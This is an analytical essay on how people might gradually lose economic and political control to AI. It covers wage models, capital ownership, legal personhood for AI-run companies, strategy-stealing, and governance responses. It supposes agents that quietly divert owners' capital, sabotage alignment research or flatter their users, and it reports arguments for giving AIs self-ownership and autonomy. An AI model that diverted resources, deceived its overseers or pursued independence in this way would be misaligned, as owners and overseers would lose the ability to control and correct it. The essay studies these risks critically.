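Wages could fall well before that point. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models work as tasks of differing complexity, with machines taking over the simpler ones first. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the work people can.) Automation lowers wages by pushing workers into fewer tasks, while investment in machines raises them by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. If there are always more complex tasks for people to move into, wages can rise indefinitely. If task complexity has a limit, wages collapse when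 automation reaches it, and they may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

A small invented economy shows how. Let *φ* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the number of machines and *L* the number of workers, and let each machine do as much as one worker at the tasks it can handle. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. With a moderate degree of dependence, output is

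*Y* = 1 / (*φ*²/*K* + (1 − *φ*)²/*L*)

as long as people do only the tasks that machines can't. The wage is the output that one more worker would add, which is (*Y*(1 − *φ*)/*L*)². With 100 workers, the economy might develop like this:

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 50% | 300 | 300 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 80% | 500 | 595 | 1.42 | 24% |
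| 90% | 900 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 10% |

At first the number of machines grows but no more tasks are automated, so workers become scarce and their wage more than doubles. Then machines take over more tasks, and the same 100 people have to share the remaining ones. In the last row, a tenth of the tasks still need people and output is five times as high as at the start, but the wage is back to its starting level. If automation had stopped at 80% and the number of machines had still risen to 900, the wage would have been 3.24.

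*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a newer model of the economy after AGI arrives. Restrepo assumes that computers can do any valuable work given enough computing power, that computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. Some work, such as producing energy and food, is a bottleneck, which means the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is supplementary, and growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo shows that computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

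If all work is a bottleneck and all workers are alike, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cL*)

where *Q* is the amount of computing power, *c* is the amount needed to replace one worker, and *A* is the output from each unit of it. A worker earns *Ac*, the value of the computing power that their work saves. The wage therefore stays above zero, but it stops rising with output, and labour's share of income is *cL*/(*Q* + *cL*). If *c* is 1 and there are 100 workers, that share is 50% when *Q* is 100, 10% when it is 900 and 1% when it is 9,900, with the same wage each time. Supplementary work doesn't escape this limit, because firms would automate it if it paid more than the computing power needed to replace it.

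Restrepo's estimates suggest how far off this might be. The world's computers can perform at most about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain perhaps 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Computing power would therefore have to grow 8,000 to 8 million times to match eight billion brains. That would take about 34 to 87 years at 20% to 30% a year, which Growiec and Prettner give as the historical pace of Moore's Law. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown much faster than this in recent years. The number of operations a brain performs is also only a rough guide to how much computing a person's job requires, so the actual time could be far outside this range.

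Restrepo also finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much as a group. Some workers could still earn less, and the argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone had to outbid data centres for land and electricity, they might not produce as much as before, which was Moravec's worry about robot industry. Restrepo thinks AGI would limit this problem by helping to expand the supply of land and electricity.

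How smoothly wages adjust depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, workers move gradually from one task to another and total wages keep rising. If the methods for automating tasks have yet to be developed, each new method can automate a task at once, and workers whose last remaining task is automated lose the premium they earned for being irreplaceable.

### The case that owners stay in charge

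AI systems gain no property in any of these wage results. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he calls very rough, that the economic case for disempowerment therefore fails as Kulveit and colleagues present it. People own the companies, robots and data centres. If agents earn no wages, income that used to go to workers goes to these owners, and people as a whole still receive all of it. The owners don't need to be good investors, because agents can invest for them. Competition doesn't force them to give property away either, since an owner can let agents make as much money as possible without supervision and still own the proceeds.

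Even if agents do earn wages, Davidson argues, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the agents, because anyone can run another copy. If an agent charges $10 an hour and its computing costs $9, other firms will run more copies until the price is close to $9, which leaves the agent almost nothing to save. Davidson adds that if agents somehow kept earning more than that, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give it to people.

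On this view, the likely result is concentrated power. For example, two households might each earn $60,000 in wages, while one also gets $2,000 a year from investments and the other $200,000. If wages halve and investment income doubles, the first household's income falls from $62,000 to $34,000 and the second's rises from $260,000 to $430,000. The richer household's income goes from about four times the other's to nearly 13 times. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to another writer's essay about a future in which such gaps become permanent, with children living in their parents' shadow and "social mobility extinct". That writer finds this future somewhat horrifying, but adds that it could have gone a lot worse. Alexander asks why the prediction might be wrong and how people could prevent it.

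Davidson guesses that extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though AI is well aligned. That is one person's estimate, but the objection behind it is sound. Falling wages alone wouldn't make owners lose control along with workers, so anyone who expects that outcome has to explain how it would happen.

### How owners could lose control

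Property rights and taxes depend on a government that enforces them, and it might care less about doing so once it no longer needed its citizens' work. People who own little would be affected first, because they would rely almost entirely on payments from the state or from owners and would have no job they could threaten to quit.

Large owners may also be at risk. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humanity's position with that of the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Within 100 to 200 years, aristocrats had at most a minor role in the new economy, and in many countries this happened without violence. They had seemed well placed to own that economy because industry needed enormous investment and they owned most of the capital and controlled politics.

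Millidge gives several reasons. Industry created new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, that grew much faster than farmland. An owner could in theory have kept up by buying a little of everything, but much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily invest in. Savers today have the same problem, since an index fund of the 500 largest companies misses most start-ups. Some fast-growing firms also need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the gains.

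Even if human owners had a monopoly on computing power, they couldn't capture all of its value to the AI-run firms that rented it. If the owners charged $100 a unit, a firm that would have paid $150 would keep the other $50. To get that too, the owners would have to charge each firm exactly what the computing was worth to it, which they could hardly know in a new and rapidly changing industry. Landlords once came closer because they knew roughly how much wheat a field would yield and could set the rent to match.

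The comparison is imperfect, though, because the industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were people with a legal right to own factories. An AI-run firm can keep its $50 only if no person owns it or its owners don't notice. Millidge sees little economic incentive to build independent agents instead of ones that obey people, and expects independent agents to arise through mistakes, hostile acts or gradual increases in autonomy. The aristocracy's decline therefore shows that a class can peacefully lose an economy it once owned, but it doesn't show that a class would lose one to software.

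Millidge's last reason applies even if AI systems own nothing. Shareholders already have much less say than managers, who know the business better and care more about it than someone with shares in 500 companies. A worker with a pension may own a small part of a shipping line through two or three funds and have no influence over where the ships go. If agents ran the line faster than any investor could follow, its owners might keep their dividends and votes without knowing what they were voting on. Millidge thinks people could pass the practical point of no return this way long before they stopped owning most of the wealth.

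The strategy-stealing argument is that people could keep their share of wealth by having capable agents copy whatever works for others, provided those agents really serve them. Owners who can't tell good service from bad may not replace an agent that serves them poorly. In Anthropic's experiment with agents that traded employees' belongings, people with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals as just as fair as people with the stronger agent did. An owner can use a second agent to watch the first, but a dishonest or careless watcher would leave the owner no better informed.

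### A small leak that never returns

Millidge argues that owners lose their dominance unless they capture all new value. If 1% goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the newcomers own part of the capital in the next round, and the original owners' share keeps shrinking. Faster growth shortens the rounds, so that share shrinks more quickly.

To put this on a yearly basis, suppose that agents divert a fraction *d* of human-directed capital each year to ends that no owner chose. The diverted capital grows as fast as the rest and never comes back. After *t* years, the share that people still direct is

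(1 − *d*)^*t*

If *d* is 1%, people direct about 60.5% of the capital after 50 years, and if it is 5%, they direct only 7.7%. The growth rate doesn't affect these shares, but it greatly affects how much people have. If all capital grows by 5% a year, 100 units become about 1,147 in 50 years. With a 1% leak, people would direct 694 of them, nearly seven times what they started with. With a 5% leak, they would direct 88, less than the original 100. Only the 1% leak would be a clear case of relative disempowerment.

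A leak of 1% would be hard to detect from returns. A typical year's return on shares might be 16 percentage points above or below the average, so an investor would need about 1,000 years of returns to be reasonably sure of a 1-point shortfall, or about 40 years for a 5-point one. Comparing a fund with similar funds removes most of this variation. If the gap between them usually varied by only two points, 16 years would be enough to detect a 1-point shortfall. But the comparison wouldn't reveal the leak if every fund's agents diverted money at the same rate. Auditors would then have to trace what the agents bought and why.

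People could lose wealth without deliberate theft. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to let AI choose investments and suppliers, and an agent rewarded for a company's size might reinvest profits that shareholders would rather receive. A fault in a widely used model could make thousands of agents overspend on the same thing. People might also allow the loss. In the most plausible version of the opposing case Davidson can construct, people come to think it's fine for AI systems to spend some resources on their own aims, even worthless ones, and those who monitor their money closely become a shrinking minority. This would require a large change in attitudes across many countries, and Davidson doesn't think it very likely.

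The assumption that nothing ever comes back is the easiest part of the example to attack. If owners, courts and tax collectors recover a fraction *r* of the diverted capital each year, the human share stops falling at

*r* / (*r* + *d*)

With a 1% leak, people would keep 80% indefinitely if recovery were 4%, and half if it were 1%. People can therefore prevent a slide towards zero without stopping every diversion, as long as they can reliably recover capital every year. They can't recover it if it is tied up in the agents that run the power supply.

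The example also assumes that diverted capital grows no faster than the rest, but it could, because people spend part of their returns. If all capital earns 10% a year and people spend half of that, their capital grows by 5%. If agents hold a pool of capital and reinvest all its returns, its share of the total would then rise from 1% to 50% in about 99 years, with no further diversion. A 50% tax on the pool's income would cut its growth to 5% as well and hold its share steady, which gives some support to Davidson's suggestion.

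Restrepo's proposals concern the larger flow of income to computing power. Governments could redistribute it as a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns. Either would give people without investments some money to spend, but not necessarily a say in what the machines produce for everyone else. Public ownership might give them that say if voters could choose how to use the computing power.

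### Letting AI-run companies hold property

Current law does much to keep capital in human hands, because an AI system can't own a factory. Some legal scholars want AI-run companies to hold property, mainly because it can be hard to tell who is to blame when agents cause harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a family that lets an agent speed up its home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to use it.

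Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI systems run and people own. Delaware's corporate law, which governs many large American companies, currently requires directors to be human. An A-corp could hold money and computing power, sign contracts, and be sued in its own name. Its owner would give an AI manager the company's digital certificate, which the manager could let other agents use for limited purposes. Only actions taken with the certificate would legally count as the company's, and they would be traceable to an identifiable owner.

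Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the agents directly. Agents need computing power and money for almost any goal, so an A-corp that stands to lose both in a lawsuit has a reason to avoid causing harm. Its managers would also have a reason to give authority only to agents that share their goals, and badly managed A-corps would eventually run out of money. But an A-corp with $1 million can't pay for $10 million of damage, so it has no financial reason to avoid causing the last $9 million. Its human owners could still be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, and requiring A-corps to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance would help.

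The same features could speed up the loss of control. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its senior AI managers, and expect the surviving companies to be those that guard their resources and pursue consistent goals. If the managers' goals differ from the owners', the owners face Millidge's shareholder problem, and the company's certificate lets the managers trade and borrow. The owners would still have formal authority, and the law could make it more useful. For instance, it could let them revoke the certificate at any time, or require the company to pay out its profits each year unless they vote to reinvest. A company that paid out all its profits could not build up capital against its owners' wishes. But these rules would also make an A-corp expand more slowly than a rival in a country without them.

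Others would go further and let AI systems own themselves. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests eventually giving agents many of an adult's legal rights, including the right to make contracts, instead of restricting them ever more tightly. An agent with something to lose under the law might have less reason to work against people. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses Millidge's account of the aristocracy to imagine people and AI systems sharing power peacefully. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Millidge's essay argues that a shrinking human share is much less troubling if AI systems, like children, deserve some control over the future.

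This argument accepts that people would lose their dominant share but disputes that this would be bad. The answer depends partly on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, which nobody has settled. Millidge recommends the opposite policy of preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially, while still allowing agents that do limited jobs under human instructions.

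Self-ownership would also be much harder to reverse than an A-corp. An owner who regretted setting up an A-corp could sell or close it, and a court could order the return of money its managers had misused. If an AI system lawfully owned its earnings, people would have no claim on them beyond tax.

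## Whether agents that follow instructions would keep people in control

An AI system that legally owned its earnings could spend them as it liked, but most agents will probably work for a person, a company or a government. If those agents faithfully follow instructions, it is hard to see how people could lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that every convincing account of people gradually losing control either requires misaligned AI or ends with a few people controlling everyone else.

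Perhaps a few dozen people lead the main AI powers and AI companies. Ordinary citizens could lose their influence over these leaders once the economy no longer needs citizens' work. For everybody to lose control, the leaders would have to lose it too. If engineers have solved alignment, each leader can ask a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser whether the present course will lead to their own removal. Davidson thinks the leaders would want to know, and that so few people could reach a deal. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their agents compete, then take charge of whatever the agents have won.

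This is why Davidson guesses that extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as a loss of control by everyone. If the first two had a 20% chance, the third would have a 2% chance, which is still high for something that might be permanent. One of the paper's authors objected in the comments that a risk only has to be plausible enough to deserve attention, and Davidson softened his wording.

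The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that it wouldn't happen if AI did what humanity as a whole would want after ideal reflection. Even if AI had only the weaker kind of alignment, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. They therefore disagree about the case where competent agents obey their developers while firms and countries compete.

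### Whether partly aligned AI would stay that way

Gradual disempowerment differs most from other AI dangers when agents don't seek power but persistently fall a little short of what people want. Davidson doubts that this middling alignment would last, because people would put millions of extremely capable systems to work on improving it. If the systems thought 100 times faster than people, each would do 300 years of thinking in three years. Agents that were already fairly well aligned would make real progress, and their better-aligned successors would make more. Badly aligned agents would make little progress, perhaps because they were sabotaging the work, and such sabotage would be the familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

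A small invented model illustrates the argument. Let *a*, between 0 and 1, measure how well one generation of agents serves people. The next generation's score is

*a*′ = *a* + *ka*(1 − *a*) − *m*

where *k* is how productive the agents' alignment research is and *m* is how much alignment slips because the new agents are more capable and harder to align. If *k* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.02, agents that start above about 0.04 improve until they reach about 0.96, while agents that start below 0.04 get steadily worse. This matches Davidson's prediction of two outcomes. But if *m* is 0.08, the tipping point rises to 0.2 and the better agents settle at 0.8, so they keep falling well short of what people want. If *m* is above 0.125, alignment declines wherever it starts.

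Davidson accepts that something like the last two cases could happen, because alignment may get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and does more complex work. He also describes agents that want only to score well on each task, so they neither sabotage alignment research nor care whether it succeeds. *k* may also not be high because agents have so far improved fastest at work that a computer can check, and nobody has a quick way to check whether an agent will still serve people well in twenty years. The argument that middling alignment is unstable may be right, but it depends on agents becoming good at the kind of research where they are now weakest.

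### Copying whatever works

Some agents may stay misaligned and try to gain influence. Christiano set out the strategy-stealing argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which holds that other people needn't lose their share of influence as a result, because well-aligned agents of similar ability can copy whatever works.

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and use that strategy. An extra mark on the board never hurts, so the first player would always win. The players can't both win, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

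For AI, the argument relies on a similar symmetry. Suppose an unaligned system controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If the people are divided into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group has an agent as capable as the unaligned system, no group is at a disadvantage. Each can expect to end up with about 1%, so people as a whole keep about 99%. They keep it as flexible influence, such as money or computing power, and can decide later how to use it. Someone who starts with nothing still has nothing, so the argument gives more reassurance about humanity's total share than about most individuals' shares.

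A thought experiment from the online debate about gradual disempowerment challenges the idea that agents that follow instructions would keep people in control. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and only the stronger team survives the week. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. The first team seems likely to win, even though its people may have lost control by then. A critic replied that the second team's AI could seek power in the same way, as long as it let people decide in the end what to do with the winnings. The critic argued that this would put the second team at so small a disadvantage that it would have an almost even chance of winning.

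The critic conceded that the odds are much worse if alignment is unsolved. For example, two AI companies might be in a race where either may lead by up to three months, with every lead equally likely. If the careful company has to stop for a month to work on alignment, it wins only when it leads by more than a month, which happens a third of the time. If that work succeeds half the time, the company's people end up in charge in one race out of six, compared with one out of two if alignment were already solved.

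They disagreed most about whether staying in charge sets careful owners back once or slows their growth permanently. A company that loses a tenth of its resources once but then grows as fast as its rival stays at 90% of the rival's size. If staying in charge instead reduces its growth from 10% a year to 9% while the rival keeps growing at 10%, it falls to 63% of the rival's size after 50 years and 16% after 200. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

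### When copying fails

Strategy-stealing can fail even when the owner has a very capable agent. It requires roughly the following:

- **Goals that agents can pursue equally well.** An agent can count warehouses more easily than it can tell whether a town is a good place to live. If training works better on goals that are easy to check, the agent that builds warehouses will be better at its job. Institutions and alliances are also easier to build around simple goals.
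- **Owners who stay alive and informed.** An owner who wants to decide later how to use their influence has to survive until then and understand the choice. Their agent can't copy a strategy that poisons the air, while an unaligned system that doesn't need people can use it.
- **Owners who keep their own goals.** A rival system may persuade people to want something else. A goal that is easy to argue for then has an advantage over one that is hard to explain.
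- **No profitable threats.** The symmetry argument works best when one side's gain is the other's loss. A system that doesn't care about a city can threaten to destroy it, and owners who do care may have to pay.

Christiano also worried that people with good agents would still give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. In the comments under the post, Wei Dai argued that an agent that respects its user's mistakes will lose to systems that don't. If the user has heard that car companies are profitable and asks for one, an obedient agent might start a bad car company. Christiano had broader instructions in mind, such as to earn a profit while keeping the user in control of the business and its earnings. An agent could follow that instruction with a strategy the user would never have thought of, but the user would have to rely on the agent's judgement of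 what counts as control.

Davidson found another gap while trying to make the best case against his own view. A few people who kept truthful agents could probably hold on to their share of wealth by copying other investors' strategies, but that share might be less than 1% of the total. If humanity then voted on how to use the resources of space, this group would lose because it would still be a minority.

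### Serving the office or the person

Kulveit's main reply is that many agents will serve organisations, such as government departments and companies, rather than individual owners. The person nominally in charge of an organisation often serves it more than they control it. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs duties from about the thirteenth century. At first, the king had a large say over the duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now has little say over the taxes or how the money is spent.

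A government faces a dilemma over whom its agents should serve. If they serve the state in general, officials may end up signing whatever the agents produce. If they serve one person, such as the president, that person becomes something close to a dictator, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the agents' goals. He also asked why agents that served the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, which include protecting its people.

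Both questions are fair, but officials may have made the goals hard to change on purpose. Suppose a country fears a coup and requires five separate offices to approve any new instructions for its military agents. If each office would approve a sensible change 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would approve it only about a third of the time. The rule would stop any one official from seizing the agents, but it would also make the agents hard to correct. A company has less need for such a rule, and its shareholders would be foolish to choose agents that ignored their votes. Kulveit's argument therefore seems stronger for governments than for firms.

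The comparison with the monarchy is weaker than it looks, because English kings didn't lose power quietly. As another reader pointed out, Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. His son regained the throne with more restrictions, and James II was driven out after he also clashed with Parliament. Later, Britain lost its American colonies in a revolution, and the French executed Louis XVI. After that, British monarchs gave up their remaining powers when asked, and kept their royal residences. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be systems that violently took over some countries while others surrendered to avoid the same fate, which is much closer to an open takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

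The reader did see one subtler cause. In Louis XVI's France, the best writers were mostly commoners, and they persuaded some aristocrats to share power. AI systems that produced most of what people read might similarly persuade some people to share power with AI. But the court tolerated Voltaire's opinions because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. Groups that wanted people to stay in charge might use AI to produce equally engaging work with 1% of the total budget.

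So the history gives little support to the idea that people lose power slowly without anyone forcing them to, though it does show that a ruler can keep a title after losing the control that came with it. Both sides should accept that the history is a limited guide, because the power that kings lost went to other people, who could argue with one another about how to use it.

### Whether good advice would be enough

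Davidson relies heavily on truthful advisers. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who also co-wrote the paper, agrees that they are the biggest reason for hope. But in 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), he says they may not be enough, because everyone may see a disaster coming and still be unable to agree on how to stop it. This happens when countries slide towards a world war and their efforts to prevent it make matters worse. Similarly, video makers who publish clickbait already know what they are doing, and giving each of them a well-aligned agent wouldn't change the fact that educational videos get fewer views.

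Duvenaud also doubts that everyone would get equally good advice. A government has good reason to stop AI from helping people build bombs, but it may also stop AI from helping them organise a very effective protest. Officials would then have agents that do whatever they ask, while everyone else would have "hobbled civilian versions", as he told 80,000 Hours. This would undermine strategy-stealing, which depends on both sides having similar agents. But the first result would be concentrated power, as Davidson predicts.

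One author suggested in the comments that the powerful might lose control too, by knowingly accepting a bad bargain. A leader might choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI take over. Once some leaders accepted, others would have to match their short-term power or lose everything sooner. Davidson answered that a leader who had well-aligned AI could hand over power to an agent that represented their interests, so the bargain involves misalignment after all. The author worried more that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI, so that competitors wouldn't use a solution to alignment even if they had one.

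Leaders may also ignore good advice. A commenter noted that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. Davidson concedes that companies might stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, and then deceive themselves about what they sell. He thinks this is unlikely to go very far, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that honesty might extend to other questions. The argument is convincing for bridge designs and tax returns, which people can check, but it is much less clear that the honesty would extend to a question such as "Will this policy leave me without influence in thirty years?"

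Duvenaud expects better AI to strengthen both the pressure to compete and people's ability to see trouble and cooperate, and he doesn't know which effect will be stronger. Even perfect advisers for every country might not resolve this, because they could either arrange a treaty that people couldn't or invent new kinds of threats and commitments that made a treaty harder to reach.

### Agents that people can switch off

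An off switch may not be enough to keep people in control. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes eight ways AI could permanently sideline people even if it shuts down when asked and never tries to prevent shutdown. These pathways are sketches rather than findings, and the post summarises an early draft of a research project whose mentors included Kulveit, Duvenaud and David Krueger, another author of the original paper.

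In some scenarios, people give up the off switch. An owner may come to believe that an AI system is conscious and that switching it off would be wrong. A company's board may remove the switch because it fears that hackers or a rival director will use it. A legislature may give AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, so developers stop building systems with a switch. Repealing the law later wouldn't add switches to machines already running.

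In other cases, the switch works but no owner can afford to use it alone. Suppose two shipping lines have agents that have begun to waste money on things their owners don't want. If both lines pause their agents for repairs, each earns $6 million that year. If neither does, each earns $3 million. If only one pauses, it earns nothing and its rival earns $9 million. Each line earns more by keeping its agents running, whatever the other does, so neither pauses and each earns $3 million instead of $6 million.

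Davidson expects a small group of leaders to escape this trap because they will face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose a line that breaks an agreement to pause can never make another. By breaking the agreement, it would gain $3 million once and lose $3 million in every later year, so it will keep the agreement if it values next year's money at least half as much as this year's. But if one bad year bankrupts the betrayed line, that line can't refuse the next deal, and the choice becomes much more like the single round that GideonF describes.

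GideonF also accepts that companies run entirely by agents could operate indefinitely without permanently disempowering anyone, as long as people could still coordinate to shut them down. An off switch would therefore not be enough if people could not agree to use it.

### When handing over decisions adds to control

Davidson objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is a loss. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over to a better, well-aligned planner could be a grave mistake. He compares leaving big decisions to people when such a planner is available to leaving them to a ten-year-old. Christiano once described an example of this choice, in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives a reason no physicist can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse it and give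 up everything beyond their own understanding.

Suppose a town owns a reservoir and wants to avoid both floods and water shortages. Its engineers manage this in 17 years out of 20, and an agent could manage it in 19. If the town lets the agent operate the gates, it gets what it wants more often. It also gains control if the agent responds to changes in what the town wants. For example, if the council decides to hold back more water for summer fishing, the level should rise. If the agent would have kept the same level whatever the council decided, the town was only lucky that its wishes matched the agent's plan.

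Duvenaud accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that a good future probably involves handing over most decisions, as long as people who thought about the results would approve of them. But approval alone is a weak test, because people may approve of a system they have stopped questioning. People who delegate keep effective control only if they also have goals formed with good information, honest reports of what the agent is doing, and a right to withdraw that they can actually use.

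To have informed goals, a council has to know more than that the agent is cheap and reliable. It has to know, for example, that the cheapest plan floods a particular farm once every thirty years. Sharma and colleagues likewise treat an accurate view of reality as part of what empowers an individual. But the council may learn about the farm from the agent itself. Even an adviser that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and Oberman concludes that "the dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence". The council should therefore also hear from the farmer.

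Councillors can check whether the agent reports honestly without understanding its model of the river. They can have it record its forecasts in advance, then compare its forecasts and reports with gauges it can't alter. If it reports one near-flood in a year and the gauges show four, the council knows something is wrong. This works because water levels are easy to measure, and it would be much harder for an agent that advises on schools.

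A usable right to withdraw means the council can put someone else in charge of the gates before the next flood season, at a price the town can afford. As long as it can, handing over the gates isn't permanent disempowerment as Sienicki and Sienicki define it. But the town has to pay for engineers, manual controls or a second supplier that it may never need. In a competitive industry, a rival could save that money. Sharma and colleagues think people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete directly with independent agents. If the winning teams are those whose members stopped asking questions, the right to withdraw could become increasingly expensive for owners to keep, even though every agent would still obey them.

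## Whether governments and the public can reverse the trend

A government could spare careful owners this disadvantage by making every company in an industry keep its engineers, manual controls or second supplier. No rival could then save money by giving them up. Voters could demand such a law, and workers could refuse to cooperate until it passed. Anyone who expects people to lose control permanently has to explain why none of this would happen, or why it would fail.

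### Resistance that the scenarios leave out

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the best-known gradual scenarios barely address whether governments and the public can reverse the trend. Jedlička criticises the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and another by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both describe many feedback loops that make matters worse. For example, a company can spend its AI profits on lobbying for looser rules, which then raise its profits. Jedlička objects that neither includes feedback in the other direction, such as laid-off workers electing a government that restricts AI. Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt, but mainly to say that a state with AI-run surveillance and police might stop it before it started.

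Workers have resisted automation before. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. This may understate the effect on threshing machines, because the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that farmers never brought them back on the old scale. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals like them, and Jedlička thinks they may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

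People whose living depends on AI would probably organise too. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" facing a resistance movement, with different results in different countries. The European Union's labour protections might soften the disruption, while China's government could control both the technology and what people say about it.

The "social singularity" of the title is the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. A forecast can prevent what it predicts, as when a flood warning leads a town to build a dyke. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would win. A failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and the record of societies recovering from earlier technologies may reflect survivorship bias. The critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it doesn't provide a way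 to estimate how often the opposition would succeed.

The writers' strike shows why success might depend on timing. The strike cost studios money because they needed scripts and could not get good enough ones from software. If agents had written everything, the studios could have waited indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the implicit influence the writers had. Resistance should therefore work best early, while companies still need the people who are resisting, but at that stage those people have lost little and have less reason to strike.

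### Whether a slow loss gives people time

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that much of the work on the problem can wait. By the time anyone can see an AI takeover or a coup coming, it may be too late to respond, and a powerful opponent will be working to defeat the response. A gradual loss of control, by contrast, would give people years to study what was happening, probably with help from capable AI. If everyone stood to lose everything, they would also have a strong reason to act.

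Governments do sometimes learn from failures. US exchanges adopted new trading pauses after the flash crash, and Congress made grid reliability rules mandatory after the 2003 blackout. But both changes followed sudden, obvious failures, whereas a grid company can lose its last manual operator without the public noticing.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments would overlook the loss of human control because of policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting larger problems that nobody can see yet. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information for officials favour whatever provokes the strongest reaction. Agencies respond by moving money and analysts from prevention to emergencies. They also delegate more decisions to AI, because human deliberation looks slow in an emergency.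 Eventually they have too few experts left to challenge those decisions, even if the public's values have changed since engineers set the AI's goals.

Sahoo turns part of this into a model. Let *C* be people's ability to contest and change the AI's recommendations. Each year it becomes

*C*′ = *C*(1 − *δD* − *αU*)

where *D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and *U* is 1 if people's ability goes unused that year and 0 if they use it. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. If an agency delegates half its decisions and its staff never exercise their own judgement, *C* falls by 13% a year, from 100 to about 8 after 18 years. In the full model the decline is faster, because *D* rises as *C* falls.

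Sahoo reports that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other settings. Giving people a formal way to contest the AI's decisions delays this to about 25 years, and protecting the budgets of agencies that work on prevention delays it to about 38. Capacity recovers only with a larger package that also reserves some decisions for people and limits how far companies can buy political influence.

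But the conclusion is built into the equation. *C* can fall or stay level but never rise, so the recovery that Sahoo reports can't come from this formula. A real agency can rebuild capacity by hiring and training people. If the agency in the example rebuilt 5 points every year, *C* would settle at about 38 instead of falling toward zero. If its staff also kept using their judgement, the annual loss would be only 4%, and rebuilding 5 points a year would keep *C* at 100. Sahoo argues that institutions won't pay for this when AI is cheaper. Some won't, but governments pay for plenty of capacity they hope not to need, such as armies in peacetime.

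The evidence behind the model is also thin. Sahoo finds that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. The paper describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which is impossible because the total is trillions of dollars. The percentages make sense only as shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. AI wasn't allocating the federal budget in those years, so at most the figures show that governments can be short-sighted without it. One of the studies Sahoo cites for how fast unused skills fade, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, is about short-term memory and, judging by its title, found no decay over time.

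The mechanism is still a fair objection to waiting. Davidson may be right that people could study a slow loss of control as it happened, but somebody would have to fund the study before there was a crisis to justify it.

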